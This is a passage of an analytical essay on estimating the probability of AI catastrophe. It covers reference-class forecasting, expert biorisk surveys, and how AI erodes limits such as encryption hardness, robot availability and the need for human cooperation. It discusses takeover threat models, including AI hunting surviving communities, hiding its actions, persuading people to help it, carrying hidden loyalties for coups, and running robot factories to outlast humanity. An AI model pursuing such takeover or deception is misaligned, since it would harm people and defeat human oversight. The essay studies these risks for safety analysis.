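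The bound holds only if the material is necessary and the 2% figure is right, and a trial of laboratory skills tests neither assumption. If attackers had a substitute that anyone could buy, the only remaining limit would be the one on laboratory success. That limit would be about 13% for a beginner with a mid-2025 model and two months to work, provided that the trial's conditions are a fair guide, but no limit has been measured for a trained biologist.

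## Comparison with forecasts from reference classes

When nobody can run a trial, forecasters often start from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. To judge whether a new restaurant will close within a year, for example, they would find out what share of other new restaurants did, then adjust for how this one differs. Some researchers have tried to forecast AI catastrophes this way, although none has happened.

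### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the author and plot of a new novel. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. People rely mainly on singular information, even when it is limited and unreliable.

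Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive guess about the new case, judges how well such guesses usually predict results, and moves the guess towards the average accordingly. If r is the correlation between guesses and results, then

corrected forecast = class average + r × (guess − class average).

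Suppose novels of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 20,000, and the correlation r between the editor's forecasts and actual sales is 0.3. The corrected forecast is 8,800. If the editor's forecasts had no relation to sales, r would be zero and the best forecast for every book would be 4,000.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduced the method to three steps for planners: find a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and see where the new project belongs in it. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished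 eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. A planner with a rail budget of £1 billion might therefore start from about £1.45 billion, without predicting which problems would arise. In 2004 the British government adopted the method for large transport projects. Flyvbjerg describes this as the method's first practical use.

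Reference class forecasting has limits that matter for AI. Kahneman and Tversky called some problems "essentially unique" because there is little or no information about how similar cases turned out, such as predicting when a cure for leukaemia would be found. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that comparable cases are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply to human extinction caused by AI, which would be unprecedented and involve a new technology.

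### Freitas-Groff's starting probabilities

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. The aim was to set a *prior*, the probability a forecaster starts with before considering the details, for whether AGI would cause human extinction and for what share of humanity's resources it would come to control.

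Five of the classes in the paper concern extinction:

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Range over fifty years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | Chance of extinction, given that none caused it | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
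| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The average for new species is more than 1,200 times the average for other extinction threats. A forecaster who compared AGI to new species would think it extremely dangerous, while one who compared it to other extinction threats might ignore it.

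The rate depends just as much on which species the class includes. About half of all species of large animals (megafauna) died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only species in the class, the rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have not wiped out any species. Averaging the same extinctions over eight species of great ape lowers the rate to 6.25%, and averaging them over about 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11%.

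Humans also took tens of thousands of years to have this effect. Freitas-Groff considered two estimates of how much of it AGI could achieve in fifty years: almost none if AGI acts as slowly as a biological species, or all of it if the speed depends on the amount of computation.

For inventions, Freitas-Groff used a standard assumption that gives extinction a 50% chance before any evidence. After n threatening inventions that turned out not to cause extinction, the estimate falls to

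1 / (2 + 2n).

A reference class of nine broad categories of invention gives an estimate of 5%, while one of about 80 individual inventions gives 0.6%. However dangerous past inventions were, neither class could include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count it. Tegmark and Bostrom had noticed the same weakness in arguments about colliders.

Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Averages of these same estimates range from about 0.03% to 4%, more than a hundredfold difference, depending on the type of average used. The 4% is an arithmetic mean, which a few high numbers can dominate, while the 0.03% is a geometric mean, which gives more influence to very low numbers.

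AGI's expected share of resources was much higher, between 5% and 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These figures draw partly on a sixth class, governments and companies, which Freitas-Groff treats as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they combine many minds. AGI could hold a share of resources without this amounting to a takeover, though, since it might use them in ways that benefit people.

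Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic, and it contains mistakes. For instance, the average for AI's future share of the economy is 30.5%, below the lowest estimate used to calculate it, 34.3%. The weights are also personal judgements. New species get the most weight, followed by other extinction threats. A reader suggested a comparison with earlier human species that met *Homo sapiens*, because AI might compete with people more directly than people competed with mammoths. Freitas-Groff replied that the extinction rate in that class was very unclear but probably similar, and had increased the weight on new species as a result.

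Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which class someone has to rely on to get a high or a low number. This is a reasonable defence of using the exercise to start a discussion, but the range is not a bound, because the true probability could lie outside it if none of the classes resembles AGI closely enough.

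### The reference class problem

According to *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007), the *reference class problem* arises when people want to give a probability to an event they can classify in several ways, and the probability can change with the classification. If a case belongs to both class A and class B, the frequencies P(X|A) and P(X|B) may differ, and the data may give no reason to prefer either.

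Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of 60-year-old smokers die within a year, but only 0.2% of 60-year-old marathon runners do. For a customer who belongs to both groups, it would make sense for an insurer to look only at people who do both, but it may have records of just three. A narrower class contains more similar people but fewer of them, and the narrowest contains only the customer. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off for books. The class of all hardcover novels supplies plenty of data but may be too mixed. The author's earlier books are a narrower class, but a new book may sell far more or far fewer copies than any of them.

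Hájek argues that versions of the reference class problem affect all the main definitions of probability, not just the frequency definition with which people usually associate it. These include the subjectivist definition, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, forecasters cannot avoid the problem by calling their figures personal judgements.

An insurer with thousands of customers can at least check which classification predicts deaths better, but nobody can do that for extinction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that estimates of this risk based on past observations are unreliable because no suitable reference class exists. The article questions such forecasts only as a basis for public policy.

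### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Researchers can also ask people for numerical estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), then the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons, collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters.

The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. Participants then estimated the same chance assuming that AI had reached certain levels of ability. One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. The institute's memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* specifies that AI had to achieve this result in the first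 quarter of 2026. Under that condition, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Assuming some other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

These figures may include accidental releases as well as deliberate attacks. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused in the institute's later survey about the laboratory trial of novices.

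The 0.3% is the median of a set of personal judgements, and neither it nor the 1.5% is a base rate. To calculate a base rate, the institute would have had to count past epidemics of this kind and divide by the number of years, and the count would be contentious because scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began. Personal judgements can differ greatly. In the later survey, which asked about a similar event, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more.

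The condition attached to the 1.5% had already been met. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team of virologists by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. AI passing the test by early 2026 would have meant much faster progress than they expected, so part of the increase may reflect other effects they thought such progress would have. People who learn that a model has passed may also decide that the test was a poorer measure of danger than they had thought. The later survey began after o3 had passed, yet its median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, far below 1.5%. This is only a rough check, because different people took part and the event being forecast also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion.

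The experts' median estimate was 1.25% for a future in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the increase over 0.3%. In effect, the experts judged that limits on access to models and materials could largely make up for the loss of skill as a constraint.

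### What each method leaves out

A base rate reflects every constraint that held in the past, including those nobody has noticed. If biological attacks have been rare, the reasons may include a lack of skill, materials or interest, and a forecaster who uses the past frequency doesn't need to know how much each contributed. The forecaster doesn't need a complete list of routes either, because the record covers every route attackers have tried. In contrast, the bounds from constraint analysis may be far too high if the analyst has overlooked some obstacles, and too low if the analyst has overlooked a route.

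A base rate can mislead badly when a constraint changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups have attempted a type of attack over a century and one has succeeded, a rate of 0.1%. Success required only a material that 10% of groups could get and, independently, a skill that 1% had. If AI gives 20% of groups the skill, the true success rate rises to 2%, but a forecast from the historical record is still 0.1%. With ten attempts a year, the first success under the new conditions would take about five years on average.

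An analyst who knew these shares would see the change immediately. The upper limit on a group's chance of success is the smaller of the two shares, so it would rise from 1% to 10%. Both limits are valid, but the first is ten times the true rate and the second is five times, and the analyst could not tell how loose they were without a frequency of success to compare them with.

Freitas-Groff's class of other extinction threats has the same weakness. An asteroid does not pursue survivors, which is one reason the estimates in that class are so low. In RAND's extinction study, the main obstacle to the disease scenario was that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI trying to find those communities might overcome that obstacle, but nobody can tell from the asteroid figures how much difference this would make. Freitas-Groff expects figures from this class to be too low because AGI could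 pursue a goal.

Kahneman and Tversky also warned that people who reason from detailed scenarios tend to underestimate the chance that something will go wrong. They called the resulting optimism the planning fallacy. For example, a builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each problem may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be substantial. An analyst who imagines how an attack would unfold may therefore overestimate the attackers' chance of success. Listing the constraints corrects for some of this, but only for the obstacles that the analyst thinks of. The same bias could make developers' plans for keeping AI safe look more reliable than they are.

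The two approaches can also be combined. Righetti uses tests of AI models' abilities to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The estimates range from 0.15% to 1.0%, depending on how much AI helps, and Righetti compares them with the views of experts and superforecasters. This method includes the constraints and produces a probability, but the probability is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, such as Righetti's figures for how many people could do the laboratory work.

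### Are extinction forecasts useful?

Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, doubted that forecasts of extinction by AI help governments make policy. The usual range of 0 to 10% gives this view some support, since a government would presumably either do nothing or treat AI as an emergency, depending on which end of the range it believed. But a government still needs some idea of the probability to decide whether a costly measure such as halting AI development is worthwhile.

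The case for explicit numbers is that people can compare and score them. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If both groups had only called a catastrophe "possible", they might never have discovered that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. The groups then worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

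Comparing numbers can also bring people's estimates closer together. After the forecasters in the biological survey saw the trial results and each other's estimates, their forecasts fell within a noticeably narrower range. This does not prove that they became more accurate, because people can also converge by copying one another.

The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022 against the answers to 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that AI models went on to achieve on three tests, while the superforecasters had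 given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. These mistakes give superforecasters a reason to check how far their low estimates of extinction risk depended on slow progress. They do not show that the estimates are too low, since AI could improve quickly without becoming likely to kill everyone.

Forecasts of rare events are much harder to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 a 0.3% chance and another gives it 1.5%. If none occurs, they will have given that outcome chances of 99.7% and 98.5%, so the result would barely distinguish them. At those annual rates, about 250 years would have to pass without such an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. If extinction occurred, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts of it.

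Researchers can often test a claim about a single constraint much sooner, as they did in the laboratory trial of novices.

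## Which constraints weaken as AI improves

The result of such a test can go out of date, as it did within a year for AI models' ability to take over simulated company networks. *Erosion* is the weakening of a constraint as AI systems become more capable, cheaper or more widely used. How fast a constraint erodes depends on its source. A constraint that comes from a shortage of skill disappears once a model has the skill, though people disagree about how much of the tacit knowledge in biology models will acquire. At the other extreme, even a much more capable AI system could not launch more nuclear warheads than exist.

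### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some limits follow from physics or mathematics and should hold for any AI. Chaos theory, for example, gives a reason to think that no AI could predict the future well enough to plan far ahead in great detail. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the state of everything in the universe and all the forces at work, and so had no uncertainty about the future. If the world were predictable in this way, a sufficiently capable AI could make such plans.

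In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement starts with an error ε that grows at a rate λ, a forecast becomes useless once the error is as large as the system's normal range of variation, L. This happens after a time of about

T = (1/λ) × ln(L/ε).

Better measurements extend a forecast only slightly, because its length grows with the logarithm of their precision. Suppose the error starts at a millionth of the normal range and grows tenfold every day. The forecast is useless after six days, and instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it only to nine. More computing power doesn't remove the problem, because quantum uncertainty rules out perfect measurements.

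Weather is the usual example. Simulations forecast it well for a few days, but their forecasts for more than about ten days ahead have tended to be worse than a guess based on local historical records. Averages are easier to predict. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

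Single neurons can behave chaotically too, though it is unclear how far the whole brain does. If chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, even a superintelligent AI might be unable to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

The main objection is that a capable planner would choose plans that don't need such predictions. People cope with unpredictable weather by building roofs. A good pinball player cannot calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it where the flippers can control it. Con artists don't know what their victims will think next month, so they watch how victims react and adjust. Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push can grow into a large effect.

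Steering of this kind requires good information about the system and repeated chances to intervene. An AI that loses contact with a person can't keep correcting its influence on them, and other people trying to guide the same system can counteract its interventions. People therefore have a reason to limit an AI's access to a chaotic system, even if chaos doesn't limit what the AI could do with continued access.

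The argument bounds only scenarios that require exact long-range prediction, and few of the threats that worry researchers seem to require it. In RAND's warming scenario, for instance, heating the planet doesn't require knowing the weather on any particular day.

### Problems that are hard to compute

Encryption relies on a less dependable kind of limit. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who recovered the primes could work out the private key. Multiplying primes is easy, but factoring the product seems to be extremely hard. In a 1024-bit key, the product has about 309 decimal digits.

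RSA relies on the unproved assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. Cryptographers trust it because people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. By contrast, Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that if a message is combined with a random, secret key of the same length, and nobody uses the key again, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the content, however much computing power they have. A better AI might help someone steal the key, since the theorem assumes that the key is secret, but no AI can make the theorem false.

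The best known attack on RSA sets an upper limit on the computation needed to break it, because a faster attack may exist that nobody has found. A defender wants a lower limit, and the only one of much use for RSA assumes that nobody will find a much better method.

AI began to test such assumptions seriously in 2026. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November AI agents working with cryptographers found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, which some older systems still use. One makes it easier to forge digital signatures, and the other to factor keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

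AI can also weaken this limit by helping people use existing methods. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software and factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days. The work took about 30 years of processor time, equivalent to about 1,100 graphics processors running for all ten days. Factoring a 2048-bit key would take far more computation than that.

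Newer systems have had problems too. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that a researcher developed with Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures. The attack halves the scheme's effective key size. Halving 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

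On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not publish their methods, and wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, American security agencies had made a similar assessment three days earlier, but the National Security Agency still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer encryption faster.

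The two companies pointed out that the weaknesses "have always existed". A shortage of skilled attackers is a real limit until AI ends it. But if an encryption system can be broken with little computation, only people's ignorance of the method prevented the attack. A bound based on the difficulty of the mathematical problem was therefore wrong from the start, an argument error that better AI reveals.

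### False assumptions and practical attacks

An assumption can be false without any attack becoming easier in practice. The *exponential time hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each with at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that the exponent in any method's running time must grow in proportion to n. In October 2026, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered, and OpenAI announced its own refutation.

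Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm offers no gain over trying every combination on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to derive many other limits on computation and can no longer do so, but the algorithm does not help anyone solve a problem of realistic size.

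A similar gap appeared in November in research on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on lattice problems. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that an AI found a quantum algorithm under which some of these problems no longer count as hard, although the algorithm appears impractical even on a large quantum computer.

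The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the current standards. Older attacks would need much less computing and are still far out of reach. The group expects the new attack to improve, but nobody knows whether it will ever need less computing than the older ones.

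Failed attacks are useful evidence too. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack on the main systems that use lattices without special structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind these systems. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking encryption, because new standards are still under consideration. At best, people will gain real confidence in the mathematical problems that withstand attack.

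AI may also prove some statements that are now only assumed. Eisele mentions a proof, which Anthropic attributed to a research version of Claude, that two classes of algebraic problem differ in difficulty. Such a proof doesn't show that RSA is secure, because a class can contain very hard problems even if factoring is easy.

### Robots as a limit

Breaking encryption takes only computation, but many other harms require physical work. RAND's extinction study listed control over physical systems as one of its four requirements. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), another RAND paper, examines how robotics combined with more capable AI could weaken this constraint.

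Vermeer and colleagues describe robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be AI. Millions of robots are already in use, if drones and self-driving cars count, but the researchers are mainly concerned about future robots that can move around easily, handle many kinds of object and run powerful AI on board. They warn that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving an adversary. If an adversary found a weakness that many of these machines shared, it could direct them all at once.

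Robots take years to manufacture in large numbers, but their software can change overnight. Suppose a country has two million robots, of which 40,000 can do a wide range of physical tasks. An attacker who needs such robots has at most 40,000, however good the attacker's AI is. But if another 400,000 have suitable bodies and lack only the software, an update could raise the limit to 440,000 without anyone building a robot. An analyst who wants a bound that still holds as AI improves should therefore count all robots with suitable bodies, not just those that are already capable.

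This is a good argument for the paper's recommendation to favour specialised designs, since a software update cannot give a vacuum cleaner hands. The authors also recommend minimum levels of security and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities. They concede that nearly all such restrictions could have an economic cost, because companies want general-purpose robots for the same reasons that make them dangerous.

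Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. Their table of threats includes catastrophic damage by states and organised groups, but not by individuals acting alone. They also noted in 2025 that developers still had many problems to solve before general-purpose robot software would be practical.

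How much the limit weakens also depends on the harm. Hijacked robots might do serious damage in a single day while people still supplied their electricity and spare parts. An AI that meant to outlast humanity would need robots that could run power stations, mines and factories, including robot factories. The limit on the first kind of harm could therefore disappear long before the limit on the second.

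### The need for other people's cooperation

Without capable robots, anyone who wants to take power by force needs other people's help, and they may refuse. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government. The attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs to persuade so many people. The authors are most concerned about systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having access to much more capable AI than anyone else.

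Suppose a coup needs ten commanders and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If AI replaces seven of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 51%. But the upper bound set by the least likely condition is 80% in both cases, even though seven people who might have refused are gone, because that bound doesn't assume the commanders decide independently. In reality commanders watch each other, so the true figures could be higher.

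The need for cooperation was never a very strict limit, since many rulers have found enough people to carry out terrible orders. AI could also strengthen this limit. If the seven replacements run on one model with only a 10% chance of obeying an unlawful order, the chance that everyone obeys falls to about 5%. The Forethought paper therefore recommends that developers build systems that refuse to help with coups and check them for hidden loyalties. But seven copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so a single act of tampering could compromise all of them.

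*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose this check without a coup. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition makes this shift hard to stop, because a company or country that keeps people in their jobs may lose out to one that replaces them with AI. The paper adds that economic, cultural and political changes could reinforce each other. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from automated companies might have less reason to protect voters' influence.

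People do not lose all their power when they stop working. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies, and laws protect people who produce nothing. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, which suggests strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing ordinary workers. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs its workers. Neither example shows what would happen if a country needed almost nobody's labour.

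People might also use AI to defend their interests, for instance to understand legislation or to notice when an institution stops serving them. Whether this would be enough depends on who controls the systems and how good they are compared with those of governments and large companies. Both the Forethought report and *Gradual Disempowerment* rely on history and theory. They give good reasons to expect the need for cooperation to weaken, but do not measure how quickly this would happen.

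### Why a bound needs a date

A bound that depends on such a constraint holds only for a stated date and level of AI capability. Constraints can weaken quickly even without AI. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives a 2012 estimate that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take a quantum computer with a billion physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. By 2019, better methods had reduced the estimate to 20 million under the same hardware assumptions.

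Some bounds have to hold in the future as well as today. For example, someone can copy an encrypted medical record now and try to decrypt it in twenty years, so a bound on the chance of exposure has to hold for as long as the record should stay private.

The level of capability is also hard to state because people have access to different models. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to make their latest discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses. A bound based on public models could therefore have been out of date before anyone outside the companies knew. Criminals who rely on open models may get the same abilities only months later, which would give defenders some time.

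An analyst who needs a bound for a longer period can allow for erosion. In the invented blackout, the 2% limit assumed that AI wouldn't help the criminals deceive an employee. If there is a 30% chance that it will, and the limit would then be 10%, the overall bound becomes

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

Listing several constraints gives less protection than it seems to if the same advance would weaken them all. Suppose a threat has three necessary conditions, which individually limit its probability to 2%, 5% and 10%. If AI removes only the first limit, the probability is still at most 5%. If each limit has a 10% chance of disappearing within a year, the chance of losing all three is 0.1% if they are independent, but 10% if a single new AI ability would remove all three.

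Examples of one advance weakening several constraints are easy to find. Capable robots would reduce both the need for human helpers and the shortage of machines, and a more persuasive AI could get more people to help it and also hide what it was doing. This has already happened to some extent in cryptography. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis undermined every limit derived from it, and CIRG notes that it has also led to slightly faster attacks on some lattice problems.

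The group therefore recommends combining encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that a single discovery is less likely to break them all. It also advises designers to make each scheme quick to replace.
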